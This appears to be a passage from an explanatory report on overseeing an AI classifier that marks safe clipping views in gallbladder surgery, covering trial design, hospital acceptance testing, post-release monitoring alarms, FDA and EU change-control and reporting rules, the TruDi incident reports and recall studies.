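The surgeon's final decision is a safeguard against a wrong green mark only if the surgeon can see that the mark is wrong in time to stop before the clip closes. Manufacturers often argue that a wrong output is tolerable because the surgeon makes the final decision. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act sets a stricter standard, requiring high-risk systems to be designed so that people can oversee them effectively and stay aware of automation bias.

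The hardest part for the surgeon is noticing the classifier's error. When inflamed tissue causes the surgeon and the classifier to make the same mistake, nothing on the screen shows that the classifier's mark is wrong. The surgeon needs other evidence, such as an X-ray of the bile ducts, a fluorescent dye that makes them visible, or the opinion of a colleague who hasn't seen the mark.

Surgeons also have little time to react. Suppose a surgeon takes three seconds to position and close a clip, and the camera loses the view just as they start. The mark goes out after 1.2 seconds. If the surgeon takes another second to notice and react, 0.8 seconds remain before the clip closes. With the ten-second majority vote, the mark would still be green when the clip closed.

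In a better design, the surgeon could first say aloud that the view is complete and then press a pedal to reveal the device's assessment. Khan and colleagues' display also stayed off until someone pressed a pedal. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) found that people relied less on wrong AI advice when the interface made them think first, for example by deciding before they saw the advice. Their 199 participants were choosing ingredients for meals, so surgeons may behave differently. Participants also disliked the designs that helped most. Because the green mark would stay hidden until the surgeon pressed the pedal, it could not prompt a surgeon who hadn't thought of checking.

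Simulations can measure how much surgeons' oversight reduces the harm from a device's errors. The harm calculation assumed that a false clearance reassures every surgeon who would otherwise have stopped. Suppose 60 surgeons face a misleading operation without the device and 40 of them stop, while 30 of another 60 stop when the device shows a false green mark. This suggests that the mark reassured a quarter of those who would have stopped, though with groups this small the true share could be nearly half. Using half as the cautious figure would raise the limit on false clearances in such operations from 1% to 2%. A device that is wrong in 5% or 10% of them would still be well over the limit.

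### What a trial of the green mark could measure

Bile duct injury is the outcome patients care about, but it is too rare for most trials to detect a change in it. *Artificial Intelligence for Automated Recognition of Hepatocystic Anatomy During Laparoscopic Cholecystectomy* puts major injuries at about 0.15% to 0.36% of operations. If the rate is 0.3%, a trial with the usual 80% power needs about 31,000 patients in total to detect a halving and nearly a million to detect a 10% reduction. Detecting the extra harm that the manufacturer decided it could tolerate, 0.03 injuries per 1,000 operations, would take more than 50 million patients in each group. No trial will be that large, so the manufacturer has to limit this harm through the false clearance rate and the simulations.

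The best main outcome is probably whether the surgeon reached the critical view before the first clip, as judged by a blinded panel. Detecting a rise from 15% to 30% takes about 240 operations, and more once the team allows for similarities within each surgeon's work. The classifier must not do the judging, because surgeons may learn to produce whatever turns the mark green. A trial could also measure:

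- how often surgeons clipped without the view, and whether the mark was green when they did
- near misses, such as a clip applier placed around the wrong duct and then withdrawn
- how often surgeons took an X-ray of the bile ducts, asked a colleague for help or changed to a safer operation
- operating time, workload, and how often surgeons switched the device off

Some of these measures can mislead on their own. Surgeons might change their plan less often because dissections were easier, or because the mark led them to continue when they should have stopped. A panel should review every operation in which the plan changed and a sample of the difficult ones in which it didn't.

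Randomising patients is simple, but surgeons who learn from the device may also operate differently on control patients, which hides part of the effect. Randomising surgeons or hospitals avoids this but requires more operations. In a stepped-wedge trial, hospitals start using the device one after another in random order, so every hospital provides data from operations before and after it starts. This design suits a device that hospitals intend to adopt anyway, but the analysis has to separate the device's effect from general improvement over time.

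The trial should include emergency operations and inflamed gallbladders, which most live studies have left out. It should also record every bile duct injury, even though it can't compare injury rates. Some injuries are discovered only weeks or months later, when a narrowed duct causes jaundice or infection, so the team should follow patients well beyond the 30 days planned in Toronto. If even one injury occurs in an area marked green, the team should pause the trial until independent surgeons have watched the recording.

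## Monitoring, updating and withdrawing a system after release

A trial may last a year or two, but a hospital can use a device for ten years. In that time, it will buy new cameras, hire new surgeons and install software updates, and any of these can change how often the green mark is wrong. The FDA's *Request For Public Comment* (2025) notes that retrospective tests and static benchmarks provide a baseline but were not designed to predict behaviour in changing conditions. It asks manufacturers and hospitals what prompts them to investigate a device and how they respond to a decline in performance. The request set no rules, so the hospital and the manufacturer have to agree on most of the answers themselves.

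### The hospital's acceptance test

A hospital should finish its acceptance test before any surgeon sees the mark. The first part takes a day or two on the bench. An engineer connects the device to every model of camera and processor the hospital owns, in the settings its surgeons use, and films a tissue model with each. The engineer then unplugs the video cable, freezes the feed and checks that the mark disappears within 2 seconds. The test should include starting the computer from cold, because a boot fault prevented Khan and colleagues' system from being used in two of its eight operations.

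The second part is silent running on consecutive patients at the hospital itself. As the comparison of broad and local tests showed, 29 operations without the view and without a false clearance are enough to rule out a false clearance rate above 10%. But a device with a true rate of 1% would fail that test a quarter of the time. If the hospital plans in advance for 46 such operations and permits one false clearance, it can still rule out a rate above 10%, and the same device would fail only 8% of the time. A hospital that removes 200 gallbladders a year would need about three months to complete the 46 operations.

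A device can pass on its overall result even if it performs badly with one camera. Suppose only 6 of the 46 operations used an older camera, and the device gives a false clearance in 30% of operations with that camera and in none with the others. The device would still have a 42% chance of passing. The hospital should either collect data from more operations with the older camera or use the device only with the newer ones.

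The hospital should repeat the bench test whenever someone changes the camera, its processor's software or the device itself. A camera maker's update can alter the colours and sharpness of the images, and hospital staff may not recognise it as a change that affects the classifier.

### The version record and the off switch

For every operation, the device should record its software version, its threshold, the camera and processor settings, and the times at which the mark went on and off. Suppose a bile duct injury from a January operation comes to light in March, after a software update in February. Investigators can find out what the surgeon saw only if they know which version was running and the manufacturer can still run it.

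In the United States, if a device's label must carry a unique identifier, each new version or model needs a new one. The FDA also suggests giving users a version history, and asks manufacturers how users will see version information when reviewing outputs.

The surgeon must be able to switch the display off at any moment, with one action and without giving a reason. The hospital should also name a safety lead, with a deputy for nights and weekends, who can suspend the device in every operating room. The manufacturer may need to disable a faulty version remotely, but it should do so between operations unless the fault is dangerous. Whenever the manufacturer disables the device, the screen should read "device off". Restarting the device should require more people than stopping it; for example, the safety lead and an engineer could both have to sign.

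### Monitoring without true labels

In everyday use, there is no immediate confirmation that a green mark was right. A panel gives a verdict only if someone requests it, and that takes weeks. An injury may take months to cause symptoms. The hospital therefore has to monitor signals that are available immediately and check a selection of recordings.

| Signal | What a change could mean | How it can mislead |
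|---|---|---|
| Brightness, sharpness and colour | New camera, changed settings, worn lens | A clear picture can still show unfamiliar anatomy |
| Share of operations with a green mark | The classifier's errors have changed, or surgeons reach the view more or less often | Two changes can cancel out |
| Abstentions and the reasons for them | Smoke, a faulty feed, an unknown instrument | A fall may mean that the input check has stopped working |
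| Surgeon overrides, such as clipping without the mark or ordering an X-ray despite it | Surgeons have noticed a weakness | A fall may mean that surgeons have stopped checking |
| Audited recordings | The error rate itself has changed | Results come late and in small numbers |

The first four signals are good at revealing large, sudden faults. Suppose the device normally abstains just before clipping in 10% of operations, and a new camera raises this to 40%. An alarm set to go off at six or more abstentions in 20 operations could alert a hospital within weeks. It would catch the change 87% of the time and give a false alarm about 1% of the time.

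False clearances are much harder to detect from output rates. In a hospital with 333 gallbladder removals a year, surgeons might reach the view in 33. With a sensitivity of 90% and a false clearance rate of 2%, the mark appears correctly in 30 operations and wrongly in 6, for a total of 36. If the false clearance rate doubles, the total rises to 42, but it already varies by about six from year to year by chance. If sensitivity also falls to 72%, the total stays at 36, even though 12 of the marks are wrong instead of 6.

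Only an audit can find false clearances, and the hospital can keep it fairly small by focusing on operations in which the mark appeared, since every false clearance is by definition among them. A panel that reviews those 36 recordings will see all six errors, while a random sample of 36 from the year's 333 would contain fewer than one on average. The panel should watch the recordings without the mark, mixed with some in which it never appeared, so that the selection doesn't reveal the device's result. The added recordings also give a rough idea of how often the device misses the view.

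Under the FDA's draft guidance on AI-enabled devices, a manufacturer's monitoring plan may cover how it will detect changes in performance and their possible causes, including changes in patients, input data and users' behaviour, and how it will correct problems and inform users. The FDA generally doesn't require such a plan for a 510(k) unless monitoring is already a special control for that type of device. For a De Novo request, the green mark's likely route, the FDA can make monitoring a special control. For premarket approval, it can make monitoring a condition of approval.

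### How little one hospital can detect

Suppose the hospital audits every marked operation and the manufacturer has justified a false clearance limit of 2%, the higher limit that simulations with surgeons might support. In 300 operations a year without the view, a device at that limit gives 6 false clearances on average. The number varies by chance, roughly following a Poisson distribution, so an alarm set at 7 would go off in many years when nothing had changed.

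An alarm set at 12 false green marks has about a 2% chance of sounding falsely in a year. If the true rate doubles to 4%, the expected number is 12, and the alarm has only about a 54% chance of sounding within the year. Even then, it sounds only after 12 operations with a false green mark.

Lowering the alarm level to 9 raises the chance of catching a doubled rate to 85%, but also raises the chance of a false alarm to 15%. The hospital could use both levels, calling in outside reviewers at 9 and suspending the device at 12. It can check the running total every week without adding false alarms, because the total never falls during the year and so can cross 12 only once.

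This example already assumes a busy hospital and a complete audit. If a panel could review only a random third of the operations, it would expect to find 2 errors instead of 6 at the usual error rate. Setting the alarm at 6 errors would keep false alarms at about 2%, but the panel would then have only a 21% chance of detecting a doubled error rate.

Pooling the counts from several hospitals helps far more than any refinement of the local alarm:

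| | One hospital, one year | Ten hospitals, three months | Ten hospitals, one year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operations without the view | 300 | 750 | 3,000 |
| Expected false clearances at 2% | 6 | 15 | 60 |
| Alarm level | 12 | 24 | 77 |
| Chance of a false alarm | 2% | 2% | 2% |
| Chance of catching a doubled rate | 54% | 89% | Over 99% |
| Chance of catching a rise by half | 20% | 40% | Over 90% |

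Ten hospitals together can learn more in three months than one can in a year. Only the group is likely to notice a smaller rise, from 2% to 3%, which would matter a lot for a device used in thousands of operations.

Pooling works best when the cause affects all the hospitals, as a bad software update would. If the rate doubles at only one of the ten, the pooled total rises from 60 to 66 and the yearly alarm has a 10% chance of sounding. Each hospital therefore still needs its own alarm, although if each alarm has a 2% chance of sounding falsely in a year, there will be at least one false alarm among the ten hospitals in about 18% of years. Grouping the pooled data by camera and software version is often more useful than grouping it by hospital, because a fault in one make of camera may affect only a few cases at each hospital.

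An independent registry would be better at collecting the data than the manufacturer, which deals with every customer but has the most to lose from a bad result. Whoever collects the data, the hospitals have to use the same definition of a false clearance and, as in external validation, the same panel. Patient privacy is a limited obstacle because the registry needs only counts, versions and a few short clips, with any frames from outside the body removed.

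### Predetermined change control plans

When performance declines, the manufacturer will usually want to retrain the network. In the United States, a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness normally needs a new submission, which gives the manufacturer a reason to delay retraining. In late 2022 Congress created an alternative, the predetermined change control plan, as the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* explains. The FDA authorises the plan together with the device, and the manufacturer can then make the changes specified in the plan without a new submission. The FDA's guidance on writing these plans, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), is final, but its guidance on AI-enabled devices in general is a draft.

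A plan has three parts, starting with a description of the planned changes. The FDA recommends a limited number of specific changes that the manufacturer can test. For the green mark, the manufacturer might list two:

- retraining on new recordings from supported cameras, to reduce false clearances without lowering sensitivity
- adding cameras from other makers, if they supply ordinary colour video of a stated minimum quality

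The description also has to specify how often updates will come, whether software or people will install them, and whether all hospitals will get the same version. The green mark should have one version for everyone, because each version adapted to a hospital would need its own full test, and most hospitals perform too few operations for that.

The second part is the test protocol, which the FDA calls the modification protocol. It sets out how the manufacturer will collect and separate data, retrain the network, evaluate the result and release the update, and it fixes the acceptance criteria in advance. The FDA wants each new version compared with both the original device and the previous version. Without the comparison to the original, four updates could each raise the false clearance rate by half a percentage point, taking it from 1% to 3%.

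The FDA also asks manufacturers that intend to reuse test data how they will keep developers from learning too much about it. The safest approach is to test each update on a new set of operations. If an update misses its criteria, the manufacturer has to record the failure and not release the update. It may test again only if it finds that the cause was unrelated to the plan, such as a corrupted file.

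The third part is the impact assessment, in which the manufacturer weighs the benefits and risks of each change, alone and combined with the others. Retraining on smoky video might reduce false clearances in smoke but raise all the scores, so that a threshold of 0.7 lets through more bad views in clear pictures. A new camera could make this worse.

Many changes a manufacturer might want to make fall outside any such plan, because the device must keep its intended use. In one of the FDA's hypothetical examples, the plan for software that assesses photographs of skin lesions covers additional smartphones whose cameras meet a minimum specification. Adding a heat-sensing camera or offering a version for patients instead of clinicians falls outside the plan and needs a new submission. By the same reasoning, the green-mark manufacturer could add another ordinary camera under its plan, but could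 add one that shows a fluorescent dye only if the plan had specified it. It could not use the plan to start locking the clip applier.

A manufacturer also needs a new submission for a change that is in the plan if it didn't follow the protocol. In another FDA example, the maker of software for ventilator settings had to use a different reference standard from the one it had described. The equivalent for the green mark would be replacing the panel of surgeons with the operating surgeon's own report. Departing from an authorised plan generally makes a device "adulterated and misbranded" under US law, and the FDA can seize such devices or seek an injunction.

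The plan removes a regulatory delay, but hospitals still have to protect themselves from a bad update. The FDA asks whether users can decline an update and whether the manufacturer can restore the previous version. A hospital should insist on both options. It can also run the new version silently beside the old one for a few weeks and ask the panel to review the operations where the two disagree, which takes much less work than a full test.

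Under the EU's AI Act, changes to a system that keeps learning after release don't count as substantial modifications if the manufacturer set them out in advance and documented them at the first conformity assessment. However, a notified body may still have to approve them under the EU's Medical Device Regulation (MDR).

### Reporting duties in the United States and the EU

Monitoring can also turn up events that the law requires someone to report. The main deadlines are:

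| Who reports | What | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| US manufacturer | Death, serious injury, or a malfunction likely to cause either if it happened again | 30 calendar days, or 5 working days if urgent action is needed to protect public health |
| US hospital | Death, to the FDA and the manufacturer; serious injury, to the manufacturer | 10 working days |
| US manufacturer | A correction or removal made to reduce a risk to health | 10 working days after starting it |
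| EU manufacturer | Serious incident | 15 days |
| EU manufacturer | Death or unexpected serious deterioration in health | 10 days |
| EU manufacturer | Serious threat to public health | 2 days |

The deadlines for reporting incidents start when the manufacturer or hospital learns of the event. The EU deadlines are maximums, and the manufacturer must report as soon as it can. EU law leaves hospitals' duties mostly to national rules. It requires manufacturers to report a statistically significant increase in less serious incidents, a requirement similar to the pooled alarm described above. When an EU manufacturer corrects a device for safety reasons, it must send users a field safety notice.

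It can be unclear whether these rules require a manufacturer to report a false clearance. Suppose the mark turns green without the view, but the surgeon notices and nobody is hurt. The manufacturer could argue that the device met its specification because the published error rate allows for such errors. But US rules also define a malfunction as a failure to perform as intended, and the EU counts an incident as serious if it might have led to serious harm. The manufacturer should decide before release which false clearances it will report, and should include any that appear while the clip applier is around the wrong duct.

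### The TruDi reports

Reports of this kind became news in February 2026, when Reuters published an investigation of AI in medical devices. It is available in Tuoi Tre News as *As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries* (2026). The main case was the TruDi Navigation System, which shows surgeons where their instruments are during sinus operations. Acclarent, then part of Johnson & Johnson, announced in 2021 that it had added machine learning to the system's software.

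By then, TruDi had been on the market for about three years, and the FDA had received unconfirmed reports of seven malfunctions and one injury. After the change, it received unconfirmed reports of at least 100 malfunctions and adverse events. According to these reports, at least ten people were injured between late 2021 and November 2025, mostly after the system allegedly gave surgeons wrong information about where their instruments were. Cerebrospinal fluid reportedly leaked from one patient's nose, a surgeon reportedly punctured the base of another patient's skull, and two other patients allegedly had strokes after damage to a major artery.

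The two stroke patients sued in Texas over operations in June 2022 and May 2023. Both allege that the AI contributed to their injuries, and one also alleges that Acclarent rushed the technology to market with a goal of "only 80% accuracy" for some of it. Reuters could not verify the allegations, and a court order kept it from reviewing the supporting material. The 80% figure is hard to interpret without knowing what the company measured. Labelling 80% of anatomical structures correctly is very different from locating 80% of instrument positions to within a millimetre.

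Acclarent denies the allegations and says it only distributed TruDi and did not design or manufacture it. Integra LifeSciences, which bought Acclarent in 2024, told Reuters there was no credible evidence of a causal link between the system, its AI and any alleged injury. In its view, the reports show only that a TruDi system was in use when something went wrong.

Both cases were continuing in February 2026, and no court appears to have ruled by early December on whether the AI contributed. In an undated advertisement titled *Dealing With a Botched Sinus Surgery?*, the law firm Morgan & Morgan invites other patients to come forward. This suggests that lawyers expect more claims, but it is not evidence of a defect.

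Investigators can't determine from the reports alone what caused the injuries. Sinus surgeons work close to the brain and the carotid arteries, and some patients suffered such injuries before navigation systems existed. The same surgeon performed both operations in the lawsuits, which makes it harder to separate the device's effect from other causes. To find out whether the AI caused the injuries, investigators would need to run the recorded data from each operation through the software with and without the AI.

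The reports can't be used to calculate an injury rate either, because nobody has published how many operations used TruDi. Reports rose roughly ninefold, from eight in three years (about 3 a year) to 100 in four years (25 a year). If hospitals also used the system nine times as often, the number of reports per operation didn't change. The FDA sometimes receives several reports of one event, and many events go unreported. Publicity can also prompt people to report events they otherwise wouldn't have.

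It is also uncertain how far the TruDi case applies to image classifiers, because TruDi is a navigation system and nobody has shown that a classifier was involved in the alleged errors. According to Acclarent, the machine learning identifies parts of the patient's anatomy and calculates the shortest valid path between two points that the surgeon chooses. Locating an instrument also depends on tracking it and on matching the scan to the patient's head, and either can go wrong without any AI. The sharp rise in reports after a software change was still a good reason to investigate, and a record of the software version used in each operation would have made that much easier.

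Reuters found two other cases that are closer to image and signal classification. One report to the FDA alleged that Sonio Detect, which analyses prenatal ultrasound images, labels fetal structures wrongly. The report mentioned no harm, and Sonio's owner, Samsung Medison, said it did not indicate a safety issue. At least 16 other reports claimed that Medtronic's AI-assisted heart monitors had missed abnormal rhythms or pauses. Medtronic reviewed all 16 and concluded that the device had missed only one, attributing some of the others to problems with data display. If Medtronic is right, counting reports would have given 16 times the true number of missed events.

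Of the 1,401 reports that Reuters linked to devices on the FDA's AI list, at least 115 mentioned problems with software, algorithms or programming. The FDA now has fewer specialists to read such reports. Current and former staff told Reuters that about 15 of the 40 AI scientists in the agency's main technical unit for imaging and software were laid off or chose to leave in early 2025. The health department said the FDA was still recruiting and applied the same rigorous standards as before. Even so, hospitals shouldn't rely on the FDA to notice a pattern of problems before they do.

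### What recalls reveal

Recalls are stronger evidence than incident reports because a company has acknowledged a problem and acted on it. In the United States, the term "recall" includes corrections, so a recalled device may have stayed in the hospital and received a software update.

In *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, Lee, Kramer and colleagues (2025) checked 950 FDA-cleared AI devices against the agency's recall database in November 2024. They used the FDA's public summaries to classify each device's clinical validation as none reported, a test on existing data, or a prospective study. Sixty devices (6.3%) accounted for 182 recalls, 79 of which (43%) came within a year of clearance. Errors in diagnosis or measurement were the most common problem, with 109 recalls.

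The 43% is a share of recalls, not of devices, and about 97% of the devices had no recall in their first year. Lee and colleagues also counted each pairing of a recall number and a device as a separate recall, so one fault in five related products could count as five recalls. They report that the share of early recalls was about double that for all 510(k) devices. Part of the difference may come from the age of the devices, because a product cleared in 2023 had no time to have a late recall. Healthcare Brew (2025) reports that the US health department said it was "not able to confirm" the study's numbers.

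Recalled devices with no reported validation averaged 3.4 recalls each, compared with 1.9 for those tested on existing data and 2.0 for those with a prospective study. After adjustment for the type of company, year and medical specialty, the odds of a recall were 2.8 times as high without reported validation (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 4.7). Publicly traded companies made 53% of the devices but accounted for 92% of the recalls. Lee and colleagues suggest that investor pressure to launch quickly may be a reason. Large companies may also sell more units and look harder for faults, so some of their recalls may be a good sign.

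The newer *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) found a weaker link between recalls and the lack of a clinical study. It followed 903 devices until August 2024, by which time companies had recalled 43, including 7.8% of the devices without a clinical study and 2.6% of those with one. Adjusting for other features removed much of that gap. For a typical device with no reported safety problems, the estimated risk of a recall within a year was 4.9% without a clinical study and 3.7% with one, and the ranges of uncertainty overlapped widely.

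Products that combined software with hardware had about four times the recall hazard of software-only products, a stronger association than any found for clinical studies. Reported problems with how people used a device were also associated with a higher hazard, although that estimate was very uncertain. Both findings are relevant to the green mark, which depends on a camera tower and on surgeons reading the display correctly.

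A clinical study may be of little value if it was done poorly. *Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use* also counts 43 recalls among 903 devices. Companies reported clinical studies for 13 of the recalled devices, but gave details of the study design for only four. The recall data support asking for clinical validation before buying a device, but don't prove that validation prevents recalls.

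### When to suspend use

The green mark is easy to suspend, because surgeons can remove a gallbladder without it. Until a trial has shown a benefit, patients lose little if a false alarm takes it away for a few weeks. The hospital and the manufacturer can therefore set strict criteria, and should write them down before the first operation, when nobody yet has a reason to make an exception. These are illustrative:

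| Event | Who suspends the device, and where | What has to happen before a restart |
|---|---|---|
| A bile duct injury in an operation where the mark was green | The hospital, in all its operating rooms | Independent surgeons watch the recording and find that the mark played no part, or the manufacturer corrects the fault |
| The mark stays on for more than 2 seconds after the picture is lost | The hospital, in all its operating rooms | An engineer finds the fault and repeats the bench test |
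| Six abstentions in 20 operations with one camera | The hospital, for that camera | The camera passes the acceptance test again |
| Twelve false clearances in a year at one hospital | The hospital, in all its operating rooms | The panel looks for a common cause, and the device passes a new acceptance test |
| The pooled alarm sounds, or two hospitals report the same dangerous fault | The manufacturer, everywhere | A corrected version passes the full test on new operations |

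The first criterion will sometimes stop the device after an injury the device did not cause. In the invented figures, surgeons injure the duct in 3 of every 1,000 operations with or without the mark, or about ten times a year across ten hospitals of this size. With a false clearance rate of 2%, a green mark would coincide with one of those injuries about once in five years. If false clearances are eight times as common in misleading anatomy, this would happen once or twice a year. Stopping the device that often is acceptable in order to examine every injury in which the mark might have reassured the surgeon.

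Suspending the version that locks the clip applier is harder, because the hospital needs ordinary appliers in the room in case the manual override fails. Surgeons who have used either version for years may have become less practised at judging the view without help. The hospital should warn them when it suspends the device, and could ask a second surgeon to confirm the view in difficult operations for the first few weeks.

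A suspension should sometimes become permanent, for example when the manufacturer can't find the cause of a fault or a trial shows that the mark doesn't help. Companies start most recalls themselves, but the FDA can order one if a device would probably cause serious harm or death, and EU authorities can have a dangerous device taken off the market. A device can also become unsafe because its manufacturer stops supporting it. If the hospital then replaces its cameras, nobody will have tested the classifier on the new cameras' images, so the hospital should remove the software before the new cameras go into use. The manufacturer should keep the last version and its records for as long as a patient could still discover an injury or bring a claim.
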